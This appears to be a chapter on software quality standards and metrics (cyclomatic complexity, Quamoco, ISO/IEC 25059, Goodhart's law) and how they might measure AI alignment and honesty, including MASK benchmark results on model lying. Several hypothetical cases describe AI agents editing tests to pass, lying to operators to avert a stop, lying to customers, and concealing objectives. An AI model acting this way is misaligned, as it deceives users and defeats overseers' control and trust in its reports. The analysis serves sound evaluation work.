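*The Quamoco Product Quality Modelling and Assessment Approach* (Wagner, Lochmann and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey in which fewer than 28% of companies used the standard quality models and 71% had developed their own. *Model-based Product Quality Evaluation with Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2014) points out that ISO/IEC 9126 provides no explicit place for thresholds or for rules about combining results. This may be one reason companies developed their own models, since they would have to supply both to reach a verdict.

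### Complexity and the length of programs

In *A Complexity Measure* (1976), Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. To compute it, an engineer draws the code as a graph, with a node for each block of instructions and an arrow for each possible step from one block to another. For a single routine with E arrows and N nodes, the complexity is

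V = E − N + 2

In ordinary structured code, V is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. An overtime routine that checks whether an employee worked more than 40 hours, and then whether the day was a holiday, has V = 3. McCabe wanted to identify routines that would be hard to test and maintain, and he suggested 10 as a reasonable upper limit.

Martin Shepperd reviewed the evidence in *A Critique of Cyclomatic Complexity as a Software Metric* (1988) and concluded that, for a large class of software, the measure was no more than a proxy for lines of code, which often did better. Longer routines contain more decisions, and they also contain more faults because there is more code to get wrong. Complexity can therefore predict faults even if decisions do not cause them. Program length confounds this measure in the same way that general capability confounds AI safety benchmarks.

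Yossi Gil and Gal Lalouche's *On the Correlation Between Size and Metric Validity* (2017) found the same pattern in 26 code metrics. The more closely a metric correlated with code size, the better it predicted outcomes such as bugs. Adjusting the metrics for size removed most of their predictive power.

Some researchers still defend cyclomatic complexity. *Empirical Analysis of the Relationship Between CC and SLOC* (Landman et al., 2016) examined 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. Complexity and length had only a moderate linear correlation for individual methods and functions, but a stronger one when summed over larger units. Complexity therefore contains some information that length doesn't, though it is less clear that this information is about how hard the code is to maintain.

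The ISO/IEC draft includes the share of modules whose complexity stays within a limit that each project sets. Although engineers have been computing complexity for fifty years, the draft gives this measure the lowest of three levels of recommendation, for measures of "unknown reliability".

The maintainability index combines several code metrics into one number. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister developed it in the early 1990s, and researchers fitted its weights to engineers' ratings of systems at Hewlett-Packard. A common version is

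MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(H) − 0.23 V − 16.2 ln(L)

Here L is the average number of lines per module and V is the average cyclomatic complexity. H is the average Halstead volume, which is the number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. Developers of the index regarded scores above 85 as good and below 65 as poor.

H and L both measure size, and they affect the index much more than V does. Doubling both lowers the index by 21.4 × ln 2, or about 15 points. A programmer would have to add about 64 decisions to every module to lower it as much through V.

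A longer version of the formula adds a bonus for comments, 50 sin(√(2.4c)), where c is the share of comment lines. If an engineer enters c as a fraction, the bonus rises steadily from 0 to 50 points. If c is entered as a percentage, a program with 1% comments gains 50 points and one with 10% comments loses 49. The formula once fitted some data, but it has no underlying theory that a user could consult to decide which reading makes sense.

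Dag Sjøberg, Bente Anda and Audris Mockus compared the index with real maintenance work in *Questioning Software Maintenance Metrics* (2012). They hired six developers to carry out three maintenance tasks on four systems with the same functions. The index and the other metrics gave conflicting results about which systems were more maintainable. Only size and low cohesion (largely unrelated parts within one unit of code) were strongly associated with extra effort. Four systems are a very small sample, but the researchers checked the metrics against hours of work, whereas many validation studies rely on opinions.

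### Counting failures

Reliability has the best record of any characteristic in the standards. Suppose the payroll program is meant to run for 720 hours in a month but breaks down three times, for two hours in total. The formulas in the ISO/IEC draft give an availability of 718/720, or about 0.997, a mean time between failures of 718/3, or about 239 hours, and a mean down time of 40 minutes. ISO/IEC recommends that engineers always use the first two measures. A manager can compare them across months or products, write them into a contract and estimate what the interruptions will cost.

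Even "failure rate" has more than one definition. Engineers usually define it as failures per hour of operation, which here is 3/718. The draft defines it as the proportion of the observation period during which failures are detected, which would presumably be 2/720. A buyer comparing the failure rates of two products has to check that both suppliers used the same formula.

Failures are also much better evidence of reliability than faults, the defects in the code that cause them. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams studied faults in IBM software and found that about a third of them would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. A team could therefore fix 90% of the known faults and leave users with most of the failures. Yet ISO/IEC also recommends always using the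 fault resolution rate, the share of detected faults that developers have fixed.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (2000), Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson studied two releases of a large commercial system. The modules in which testers found the most faults before release were among those with the fewest faults afterwards. The modules with the most faults after release had looked relatively clean in testing, so a low fault count before release was not a sign of quality. Perhaps testers had examined some modules more thoroughly and so removed more of their faults.

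For alignment, this favours recording what systems do in operation over counting the flaws testers find. However, engineers can't measure the rate of a failure that is too rare to observe, a limit that a later section discusses.

### Quamoco

The most thorough attempt to make the whole tree work was Quamoco, a German research project in which universities and companies such as SAP and Siemens invested 558 person-months. Its participants kept the ISO/IEC 25010 characteristics at the top and linked them to the measures through "product factors", which are concrete properties of the code, such as duplicated passages. They also recorded why each factor should help or harm a given characteristic. The resulting model has 202 factors with such effects and 526 measures, nearly all of which software tools can collect automatically.

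Wagner and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mistake in Java. "NaN" is a special value meaning "not a number", and Java never treats it as equal to anything, including itself. A programmer who checks whether x equals NaN therefore always gets the answer "no". The calculation then has four steps:

1. A tool counts the mistakes. It finds 6 in the 2,759,369 lines of the Java platform, or 2.17 per million lines.
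2. A utility function converts this density into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 for no mistakes and falls in a straight line to 0 at 8.5 per million lines, a limit that the researchers derived from a sample of other programs. The Java platform gets 0.74.
3. The model combines related scores using weights based on experts' rankings. A similar mistake scores 0.89 and counts three times as much, so the factor gets 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.85.
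4. The same kind of weighted sum, repeated further up the tree, gives 0.82 for functional correctness.

ISO/IEC measures this sub-characteristic by counting incorrect functions, but Quamoco measures it from patterns in the code. A payroll program could avoid all these patterns and still calculate overtime from last year's rates.

To make the scores easier to understand, the project converted them into German school grades, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). *Operationalised product quality models and assessment* (2016) explains that the cut-offs come from spelling tests, in which a pupil who misspells more than 10% of the words gets a 6. The Java platform's 0.82 is therefore a 6. When the researchers graded 120 systems for overall quality, the grades spread across the whole scale. That spread makes the grades useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that a 6 is bad enough to worry about.

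The main validation study compared the model with the judgement of nine experienced Java programmers, who had ranked five open-source products.

| Product | Experts' rank | Quamoco grade | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 1 | 1.87 | 57,213 |
| Log4j | 2 | 3.36 | 30,676 |
| RSSOwl | 3 | 3.14 | 82,258 |
| TV-Browser | 4 | 4.02 | 125,874 |
| JabRef | 5 | 5.47 | 96,749 |

The model ranks the five products in the same order as the experts, except that it swaps Log4j and RSSOwl, which are adjacent. Without ties, the rank correlation for five products is 1 − 6D/120, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 2, so the correlation is 0.9, with a p-value of 0.05. Wagner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 and a p-value of 0.002 because they rounded the grades, which turned the disagreement into a tie.

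Ranking the five products from shortest to longest gives D = 4 and a correlation of 0.8. Five products are too few to show whether Quamoco's 526 measures predict the experts' ranking better than a line count does. Quamoco adjusts many of its measures for size, so it does more than count lines, but a larger study would be needed to show what it adds.

The project's other tests gave weaker support:

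- Wagner and colleagues compared the model with one company expert's ranking of five subsystems. The correlation was 0.32 for overall quality and 0.67 for maintainability, and neither was statistically significant. The model ranked one subsystem last that the expert had placed joint second.
- Developers of software for steel production had deliberately improved its maintainability, without using code analysis tools. The grade duly improved over four versions, from 3.63 to 3.17. But it had improved more, from 4.15 to 3.34, between two earlier versions, for which the researchers had no information about quality work.
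- Eight practitioners looked at the model's assessment of a system they worked with. They found the method transparent and much easier to adopt than the ISO/IEC standard, but they were undecided about whether the results were valid.

Quamoco shows that engineers can build a complete quality model that gives repeatable results and lets a critic trace any grade back to lines of code. A similar model for alignment would improve on a bare score. However, Quamoco's validation is much less thorough than the model itself. It relies almost entirely on expert opinion because the researchers had no direct data on the products' quality. If AI systems concealed their objectives, even experts would have little basis for ranking their alignment.

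### Security and the people who attack it

Security is the closest precedent for alignment because it involves opponents who adapt. In its draft, ISO/IEC measures "resistance to hacker attacks" as X = A/B, where A is the number of penetration attempts that failed during security testing and B is the total number of attempts. ISO/IEC recommends that engineers always use this measure.

The value depends heavily on the tester. Suppose one tester runs a tool that makes 1,000 crude attempts, all of which fail, and then finds a way in by hand. The product scores 1,000/1,001, or 0.999. Another tester makes 10 careful attempts on the same product and succeeds three times, so it scores 0.7. Neither figure predicts what attackers will do, since they can repeat whatever works. Publishing a way to break into the payroll program also invites more break-ins, whereas the conditions that make it crash don't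 become more common when they are published.

Security scores can also change when the product doesn't. One measure in the draft is the share of a product's encryption algorithms that are neither broken nor unacceptably risky. This share drops when a researcher publishes a successful attack on one of them, although the product was just as vulnerable before.

Vilhelm Verendel surveyed research on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008 in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009). Researchers had borrowed methods from reliability theory, economics and other fields, but had rarely compared the results with data from systems in operation. Many of the borrowed assumptions also had little empirical support in security. For example, reliability models often treat failures as independent random events, but attackers choose their targets and learn from each other. The survey found a lack of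 validation, which doesn't prove that security can't be measured.

Cormac Herley made a more fundamental argument in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack that nobody has tried might succeed. The claim that any system without a certain protection is insecure therefore can't be refuted, since a critic would have to show that a system without the protection is secure. Herley concludes that new information can add protections to the list of requirements but can never remove one.

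A critic can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, such as that accounts without the protection get hijacked more often. Hijackings can be counted, so evidence could refute the claim. But it would cover only the frequency of a known kind of attack, not security in general.

Nearly the same argument applies to takeover avoidance, because a misaligned system can have a clean record. The claim that every system without a particular safeguard is misaligned can't be refuted either. Alignment adds a further difficulty because an AI system with a concealed objective would itself be responding to the test, whereas hackers are separate from the product they attack.

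### Why some measures lasted

Crashes are bad in themselves under any theory of quality. They also recur, so an engineer who predicts next month's failure rate soon learns whether the prediction was right. Complexity matters only as an indicator of something else, such as maintenance cost, and for decades many engineers used it without checking whether it tracked that cost. When researchers did check, they often found that code length was an equally good indicator.

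Measures of the same subject can fare differently, as two measures of security vulnerabilities show. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a formula to turn expert judgements into a severity score from 0 to 10. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) compared these scores with records of real attacks. They found that fixing a vulnerability just because it had a high score was no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which Jay Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability. This is only a small part of security, but the estimates can be compared with later attacks, so users can find out how well the system works and its developers can refit the model when attackers change their habits.

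By this standard, some parts of alignment look more promising than others. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and the log shows that it didn't, an engineer can count the false report much like a crash, though the count doesn't show whether the agent was dishonest or just mistaken. Corrigibility is hard to measure for a different reason. Operators rarely order a shutdown that a system has any reason to resist, so there are few occasions from which to calculate a rate of resistance.

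### Goodhart's law

A measure that passes all these checks can still fail once people start to pursue it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular wording of the idea came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

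David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The mildest is purely statistical and involves no cheating. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent random error, both normally distributed. Among products whose score is m points above average, the expected advantage in quality is

m × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

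If the variance of true quality equals the variance of measurement error, a product that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average. A buyer who picks the chatbot with the highest honesty score should therefore expect it to be somewhat less honest than its score suggests, even if every developer was scrupulous.

A measure can also fail because someone can raise the score without affecting quality. Code coverage, which ISO/IEC recommends using where appropriate, is the share of the code that runs during testing. A programmer can call the overtime routine in a test and never check the answer, which raises coverage but detects little except crashes. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Among sets with the same number of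 tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to detect faults, and they advised against using coverage as a target. Complexity limits are just as easy to satisfy without improving the code. A programmer can split a routine with 15 decisions into two with 7 and 8, so that both stay under McCabe's limit of 10, but whoever maintains the code then has to follow the same logic across two places.

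In *Software Engineering Metrics: What Do They Measure and How Do We Know?* (2004), Cem Kaner and Walter Bond examined how metrics affect people. If managers judge testers by the number of bugs they report, testers have a reason to look for many superficial bugs and spend less time investigating serious ones or helping colleagues. Kaner and Bond therefore propose identifying any metric's foreseeable side effects before adopting it.

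The best-documented case in software is a set of test programs that the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes for comparing processor speed. Computer makers run the tests themselves and may choose their own compilers, which translate the programs into instructions for the processor. In the early 1990s SPEC dropped a program called matrix300 because new compilers had raised its scores several times over, far more than they sped up other programs. In 2024 SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant after finding that an Intel compiler used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to apply an optimisation of little use elsewhere. The processors really did run the test as fast as reported, but the results were no longer good evidence of how fast they would run other programs.

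SPEC could deal with this because its rules require optimisations to benefit more than the test programs, and because experts could inspect what the compiler did. It could also replace the tests, and buyers who doubted a score could time the software they planned to run. An AI system trained on an honesty score is in much the same position as Intel's compiler, but fewer of these remedies are available. Developers can replace the test questions, but inspecting what training has changed inside the system is much harder than inspecting an optimisation, and buyers cannot directly observe whether the system believes what it says.

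## What the quality standards for AI already cover

ISO and IEC have extended their product quality model to AI. The extended model has no characteristic called alignment, but several of its sub-characteristics are close to it, especially those about stopping a system and disclosing how it works.

### The model and its second edition

ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 25059, changes the general model only where AI systems differ from ordinary software. AI systems can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and change during operation. The standard adds five product sub-characteristics and amends a sixth, functional correctness. It also adds "societal and ethical risk mitigation" to the separate model for quality in use. The European standards body CEN adopted the text unchanged in August 2024, according to ISO/IEC's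 *Software engineering* (2024).

| Sub-characteristic | Belongs to | Degree to which... |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (amended) | Functional suitability | the system gives correct results with the needed precision |
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | it can learn accurately from data or its own past actions and use this in later predictions |
| Robustness | Reliability | it keeps its level of functional correctness under any circumstances |
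| User controllability | Usability | a user can appropriately intervene in time |
| Intervenability | Security | an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard |
| Transparency | Usability | appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders |

A property's absence from this list doesn't mean the committee rejected it. Natale (2022) reports in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* that the same working group was defining explainability and safety in other standards.

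CEN's *Software engineering* (2025) contains the draft second edition. National standards bodies voted on it from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. The draft adopts the 2023 version of the general model, including its safety characteristic, and renames usability "interaction capability". It adds environmental sustainability and a quality model for AI services, but nothing on alignment. The text still needed work, since its definition of "control" includes a note about social sustainability, apparently copied from the entry above.

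In June 2026, the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* still listed the draft at the close of voting. By September, *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from the software architecture project arc42, listed it as a final draft, the last stage before publication. CEN gives a publication date of 18 July 2027, so the 2023 edition is presumably still in force.

Neither edition gives formulas for the new sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC's 2024 guidance on evaluating AI systems, TS 25058, refers engineers to the older measurement standard for most conventional properties. It too sets no thresholds, and it doesn't specify exact measures, so evaluators have to construct their own for now. ISO/IEC is working on a second edition of TS 25058 that will contain a set of measures, but the project was at an early stage in June 2026.

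### Correct often enough

ISO/IEC warns in a note to its definition of functional correctness that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". The buyer of an AI system therefore has to specify a tolerable error rate, whereas the buyer of a payroll program can demand that every function work. The tester then has to show that the AI system's true error rate is probably below that limit.

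*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this. One of its two test cases was a system that uses photographs to estimate the free space on oil platforms' cargo decks.

1. The company set a limit: at least 70% of the estimates had to fall within a range that an expert had worked out by hand.
2. The testers collected 42 images that experts considered representative. The system got 35 right, or 83%. Shadows, fog on the camera and containers the colour of the deck caused the errors.
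3. A computer drew 1,000 new samples of 42 from these results, with repetition, to estimate how much the score might vary by chance. The mean was 0.834, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.714 to 0.929.
4. The testers calculated a capability index:

index = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower bound of the interval)

This gives (0.834 − 0.70) / (0.834 − 0.714), or about 1.12. Albertini and colleagues treat values below 1 as unacceptable and values above 2 as excellent.

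The index exceeds 1 exactly when the lower bound exceeds the limit, so it is a sensible check on whether the testers have enough evidence. But it is a poor measure of how good the system is. If the testers had collected 168 images and the system had again got 83% right, the interval would be about half as wide and the index would be about 2.2. The system's rating would have risen from barely adequate to excellent even though the system was no better. The researchers adapted their index from a manufacturing index that uses the spread of the individual products, which doesn't shrink with more testing.

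Their second case was a credit card fraud detector that caught 8,951 of 9,033 frauds, or 99.1%, against a lower limit of 98%. They report an index of 1.98. With 9,033 cases, the interval should be about a third as wide as theirs and the index should be above 5, so they presumably resampled a smaller set.

The same approach could give a confidence interval for the number of false statements or disobeyed orders. Someone would still have to set the limit. Albertini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, one of whom doubted that this was feasible for "problems that are too abstract". Few buyers could say what rate of deliberate deception they would accept.

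A low error rate can also hide a pattern. The 82 frauds that the detector missed might be scattered at random or all come from one merchant whose frauds the detector has learned to let through. Recall is 99.1% in both cases. Sampling each merchant separately would reveal the difference, but a tester would only do this if they suspected that merchants mattered.

### Robust at doing what?

A simple measure of robustness would be a system's correctness under disturbed conditions divided by its correctness under normal ones. A system that falls from 95% to 76% scores 0.8. A system that is right 60% of the time in all conditions scores a perfect 1, because robustness means maintaining a level of correctness, whatever that level is.

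"Under any circumstances" suggests that the worst result should count rather than the average. A system that is 95% correct in 99 conditions and 10% correct in the hundredth still averages about 94%. For goal fidelity, the hundredth condition may be the only one that matters, because it may be where pursuing another goal yields more reward.

In practice, ISO/IEC guidance narrows the task by having testers define a bounded domain of normal operation and measure robustness there. Testers then add tests of rare events and attacks and look for the system's breaking points, but they can only include the events they think of. The circumstances a system may face also include being unobserved, which is not among the examples in ISO/IEC's 2023 model. Those examples include adversarial inputs and external interference.

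The programming agent that edits the tests may look extremely robust if the evaluator counts passed tests as correct results, because editing the tests works in any programming language. A robustness measurement can reveal a lack of goal fidelity only if the evaluator counts repaired programs instead and includes conditions that make cheating easy.

### The stop control

User controllability and intervenability both concern whether a person can step in. ISO/IEC considers intervenability more fundamental than ordinary operability because intervenability is meant to prevent harm. Operators need to be able to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one.

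The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a specification on controllability. It defines a controller as an authorised human or other external agent, and a control point as a part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a switch. In the draft second edition of the AI quality model, CEN uses "controller" where the 2023 text has "a human or another external agent". Because a controller must be authorised, this change brings user controllability a little closer to corrigibility, which concerns orders from people entitled to give them.

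For each control function, ISO/IEC suggests checking four things:

- whether the system does what a correct instruction requires, and stays as it is after an incorrect one
- how long the process takes
- whether the control still works when testers deliberately introduce faults
- how many operations the controller has to carry out

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies and gives its operators a stop button. A tester presses the button 200 times, sometimes with a failing network connection, and the agent stops buying within two seconds 198 times. The button scores 0.99, and using it takes one press.

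Now suppose that the agent is disposed to talk operators out of using the button. Whenever someone opens the stop panel, it sends a message claiming that a stop would delay everyone's wages, which is untrue. Over a year, operators decide to stop the agent 50 times but change their minds in 20 cases after reading the message. What the company cares about is how often a decision to stop leads to a stop:

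share of decisions that lead to a stop = share that lead to an order × share of orders that work

This is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. The tester measured only the second factor, because someone who presses a button 200 times for a test isn't making a decision they could abandon. The agent scores well on intervenability but badly on corrigibility.

The definition of user controllability may already cover this case, since a deceived operator can't "appropriately" intervene, but none of the four checks would detect the problem. An evaluator could add a fifth check that counts abandoned stops, though some of those would be legitimate, such as when an agent truthfully warns that a sudden stop will corrupt a database. To separate legitimate cases from deceptive ones, the evaluator has to judge whether the agent's message was honest, so this measure of corrigibility would depend on a measure of honesty.

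The rule about incorrect instructions creates a similar difficulty. For a mechanical switch, an incorrect instruction is presumably a garbled or unauthorised one. But a language model interprets its instructions, so it might classify an order that conflicts with its objective as incorrect and carry on.

A buyer needs both properties, because an agent can also be corrigible when its operators can't intervene in time. For example, the agent might accept every authorised shutdown without resistance, but a badly designed network might take ten minutes to deliver the order.

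### Transparent documents, dishonest conversation

To measure transparency, an evaluator could list the information that a provider should disclose and calculate the share it has disclosed. The items ISO/IEC mentions include design goals, assumptions, training data, performance benchmarks and logs. A provider that discloses 18 of 20 listed items would score 0.9.

A hotel-booking assistant whose provider discloses all 20 would get full marks for transparency. Customers who feel rushed book more often, so the assistant could still lie to them by saying that only one room is left when its database shows 15.

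The ISO/IEC guidance recommends that risks be communicated in a "clear, accurate, timely, honest and complete manner", but it addresses this to the organisation, not to the AI system. The definition of transparency covers information about the system, so it excludes what the assistant says about hotel rooms. It would arguably apply if the assistant falsely denied that its provider earns a commission, because that is information about the system.

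Transparency can still help expose dishonesty. Good logs let an engineer compare what an agent did with what it reported. Documented design goals are less useful for checking goal fidelity, because they record what the developers wanted rather than what the system ended up pursuing.

### When more is not better

According to both editions, greater functional adaptability generally improves results but makes unhelpful outcomes more likely in some systems. CEN's draft says the consequences of adaptability don't fit a "straight-line linear scale (e.g. bad to good)". ISO/IEC explains that a system that learns from its own earlier decisions can reinforce a choice that was initially very uncertain.

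Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants from one district because of a few defaults. The rejected applicants get no loans, so the model gets no data on whether they would have repaid. If the model then learns from its own decisions, counting each rejection as a bad risk, it will reinforce its mistake, and the more adaptable it is, the sooner this will happen.

An engineer might measure adaptability on a ratio scale, such as the number of days a system takes to respond to a change in the data, and still not know whether faster is better. This problem is different from the one with ordinal grades, where nobody knew how far apart the grades were.

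Adaptability probably doesn't differ from other quality characteristics in this respect, although ISO/IEC presents it as different. A stop button that any visitor can press is not better than one reserved for operators, and a bank that publishes every detail of its fraud detector helps fraudsters. The definitions allow for this with the words "appropriately" and "appropriate", which leave the evaluator to decide how much control or disclosure is right.

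Some obvious measures of alignment have the same defect. Suppose an evaluator measures corrigibility as the share of orders a system obeys, using 100 orders from authorised operators and 20 from impostors. System A obeys all 120 and scores 1. System B obeys the operators and refuses the impostors, so it scores only 0.83 (100/120), although it is clearly the better system. Counting the two groups separately fixes this. A then scores 1 for obeying operators and 0 for refusing impostors, B scores 1 for both, and a higher value is better on each measure.

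Splitting works here because the evaluator knows who is authorised. Goal fidelity is harder to handle, because greater fidelity to a badly chosen goal can lead to worse results. Honesty in the narrow sense is easier, since fewer lies are always better, but a general willingness to disclose information is best at some level below the maximum. Quality models that add up weighted scores, such as Quamoco, need a higher score to mean better quality on every measure.

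### What researchers and practitioners have proposed

Researchers who want to improve the standard, or developers who write about the qualities they care about, could also propose new quality attributes. Two reviews suggest that neither group has paid much attention to alignment.

*Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi et al., 2026) reviews 33 studies published between January 2020 and January 2026, selected from 3,628 records. The largest group, 13 studies, dealt with the limits of existing quality models. Their criticisms of ISO/IEC 25059 include too few AI-specific sub-characteristics, missing metrics and thresholds, and incomplete coverage of the EU AI Act's requirements.

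Some proposed remedies come close to alignment. One extension adds a "Humanity" dimension, based on a survey of practitioners, and more than 30 sub-attributes. Another adds three dimensions and 35 sub-attributes for safety-critical systems. A third study argues that definitions of quality should reflect human agency and oversight. But none of the additions that Hamdani and colleagues describe is called alignment. They restricted their search to software engineering and to phrases such as "AI software" and "quality attribute", so they would have missed most alignment research by machine learning specialists. Their result mainly shows that software engineering and alignment research rarely overlap. They also found that much of the work on quality models was conceptual or at an early stage, so a longer list of attributes would not by itself produce better measures.

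*A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the practitioners' view, drawing on 106 blogs, white papers, project documents and similar sources about software built around generative AI. The sources mentioned maintainability and scalability most often. Among AI-specific attributes, the review highlights adaptability and observability (how well developers can tell what a running system is doing). Alignment comes up as something developers do to a model by training it on human feedback, rather than as one of these main attributes.

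Some of what these practitioners value is in tension with intervenability. Cao and colleagues identified autonomous, agent-like behaviour as a key characteristic in 25 of the sources, and they describe its goal as minimising human intervention. However, more than 60% of their material is documentation from open-source projects, which is read by developers, who care about maintenance. Many of these developers also build on models that other companies have trained, and may regard alignment as those companies' job.

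### Covered, partly covered and absent

The table compares the AI quality model with the properties a specification of alignment would need. A property is "covered" if the model names it and an evaluator could construct a reasonable measure of it today.

| Property | Nearest sub-characteristic | Coverage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable error rate on specified tasks | Functional correctness | Covered | A limit, which the buyer has to set |
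| Stop control that works in time | Intervenability, user controllability | Covered | A limit on the delay |
| Disclosure by the provider | Transparency | Covered | An agreed list of items |
| Steady performance in new conditions | Robustness | Partly covered | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Corrigibility | Intervenability, user controllability | Partly covered | The system's influence on the decision to intervene |
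| Goal fidelity | Functional correctness, robustness | Partly covered | Which goal lies behind the correct results |
| Honesty of the system about itself | Transparency | Partly covered | Whether the system believes what it says |
| Honesty of the system about other matters | None | Absent | A definition and a measure |
| Freedom from concealed objectives | None | Absent | A definition and a measure |

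## Honesty as a sub-characteristic

To measure honesty by counting lies, an evaluator must first establish what the system believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Honesty otherwise looks like the easiest of the three proposed parts of alignment to measure, since chatbots make huge numbers of statements and each lie is a single event.

### Lies and their neighbours

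Honesty rules out lying, traditionally defined as stating what one believes to be false with the intention that someone else believe it (James Edwin Mahon, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008).

Some philosophers argue that lying doesn't require an intent to deceive. In an example by Thomas Carson, a student who has plainly cheated tells the dean that he didn't, because the dean only punishes students who confess. The student doesn't expect to fool anyone, yet many people would call this a lie. The same question arises when a user asks a chatbot for a paragraph claiming that the moon landing was faked. The user knows the claim is false, so under the traditional definition the chatbot lies only if it intends to mislead some other reader.

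*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is honest if it states only what it believes. Suppose an assistant that sells used cars doesn't know when a car was last serviced and makes up a date. It hasn't lied in the traditional sense, because it doesn't believe the date is wrong, but it fails the stricter test because it doesn't believe the date is right either. Under the traditional definition, measures of accuracy and calibration would have to catch such inventions.

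The car assistant can also illustrate how honesty differs from four properties that people often confuse with it.

| Property | What it requires | Honest without it | Dishonest with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beliefs match the facts | The assistant repeats a wrong mileage from the dealer's records | It knows the true mileage and quotes a lower one |
| Calibration | Claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time | It is sincerely sure of guesses that often prove wrong | It quotes the average risk of a fault for every car, although it knows which cars are faulty |
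| Candour | The speaker volunteers what the listener would want to know | It declines to discuss a car's accident history | It lists nine faults unasked and denies the tenth |
| Consistency | The answer stays the same however the question is put | It changes its view when a reworded question leads it to different records | It tells every buyer the same lie |

The calibration example is the least obvious. Suppose 30 of 100 cars have a fault, and the assistant tells each buyer there is a 30% chance that their car is faulty. The assistant is perfectly calibrated because 30% of the cars are faulty, but it doesn't believe the figure for any of them.

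Researchers have measured several of these properties as honesty. *Alignment for Honesty* (2024) follows Confucius in defining an honest model as one that candidly answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't. An assistant that declines to discuss accidents would fail this test even if it hadn't lied. *MoHoBench* examines how models respond to more than 12,000 questions about images that can't be answered from the images alone. Both properties are worth having, but neither benchmark's score shows whether a system lies.

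Evans and colleagues would rather regulate truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements whatever the speaker believes. An evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what a belief is. They also point out that a system can have many interacting parts, much like a company. If a spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false, the company misleads the public even though no single speaker has lied.

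Truthfulness is close to functional correctness, and measuring it as an error rate can miss a pattern in the errors. Two car assistants that each make 50 false statements in 1,000 are equally truthful. But if the first one's errors are mixed and the second one's all make a car sound better than it is, only the second gives reason to suspect lying.

### How MASK separates lies from errors

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built the best-known test that makes this separation. Richard Ren had also led the safetywashing study, which found that TruthfulQA scores closely followed general capability. MASK compares what a system says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake:

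1. Each example starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. The evaluator gives the system a pressure prompt, which makes a false statement useful without directly ordering a lie. For this proposition, it might ask for a press release praising a government that has all but abolished poverty.
3. The evaluator also asks about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions there are two more questions about related details. If the answers conflict, the system counts as having no belief.
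4. A second language model, the judge, extracts the position that each answer takes. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no position.
5. A program compares the positions. If the press release contradicts the neutral answers, the system has lied. If it takes no position, the system has evaded.

The benchmark computes accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the facts.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which the researchers keep 500 private to detect models that have only learned the public ones. Each example pressures a system to do one of six things: deny a well-known fact, deny a fact that only the system has been given, stick to an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a false draft or write disinformation. People wrote the pressure prompts by hand to avoid placeholder names such as "ABC Company" or "John Doe", which make a prompt look like a test.

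Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models. The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last two are derived from them.

| Model | Lies | Truthful answers | Neither | 100% minus lies | Truthful share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
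| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

The official honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with an accuracy of only 23%, scores highest of all the models because it usually evades or has no stable belief to contradict. When it does take a clear position, it lies about half the time.

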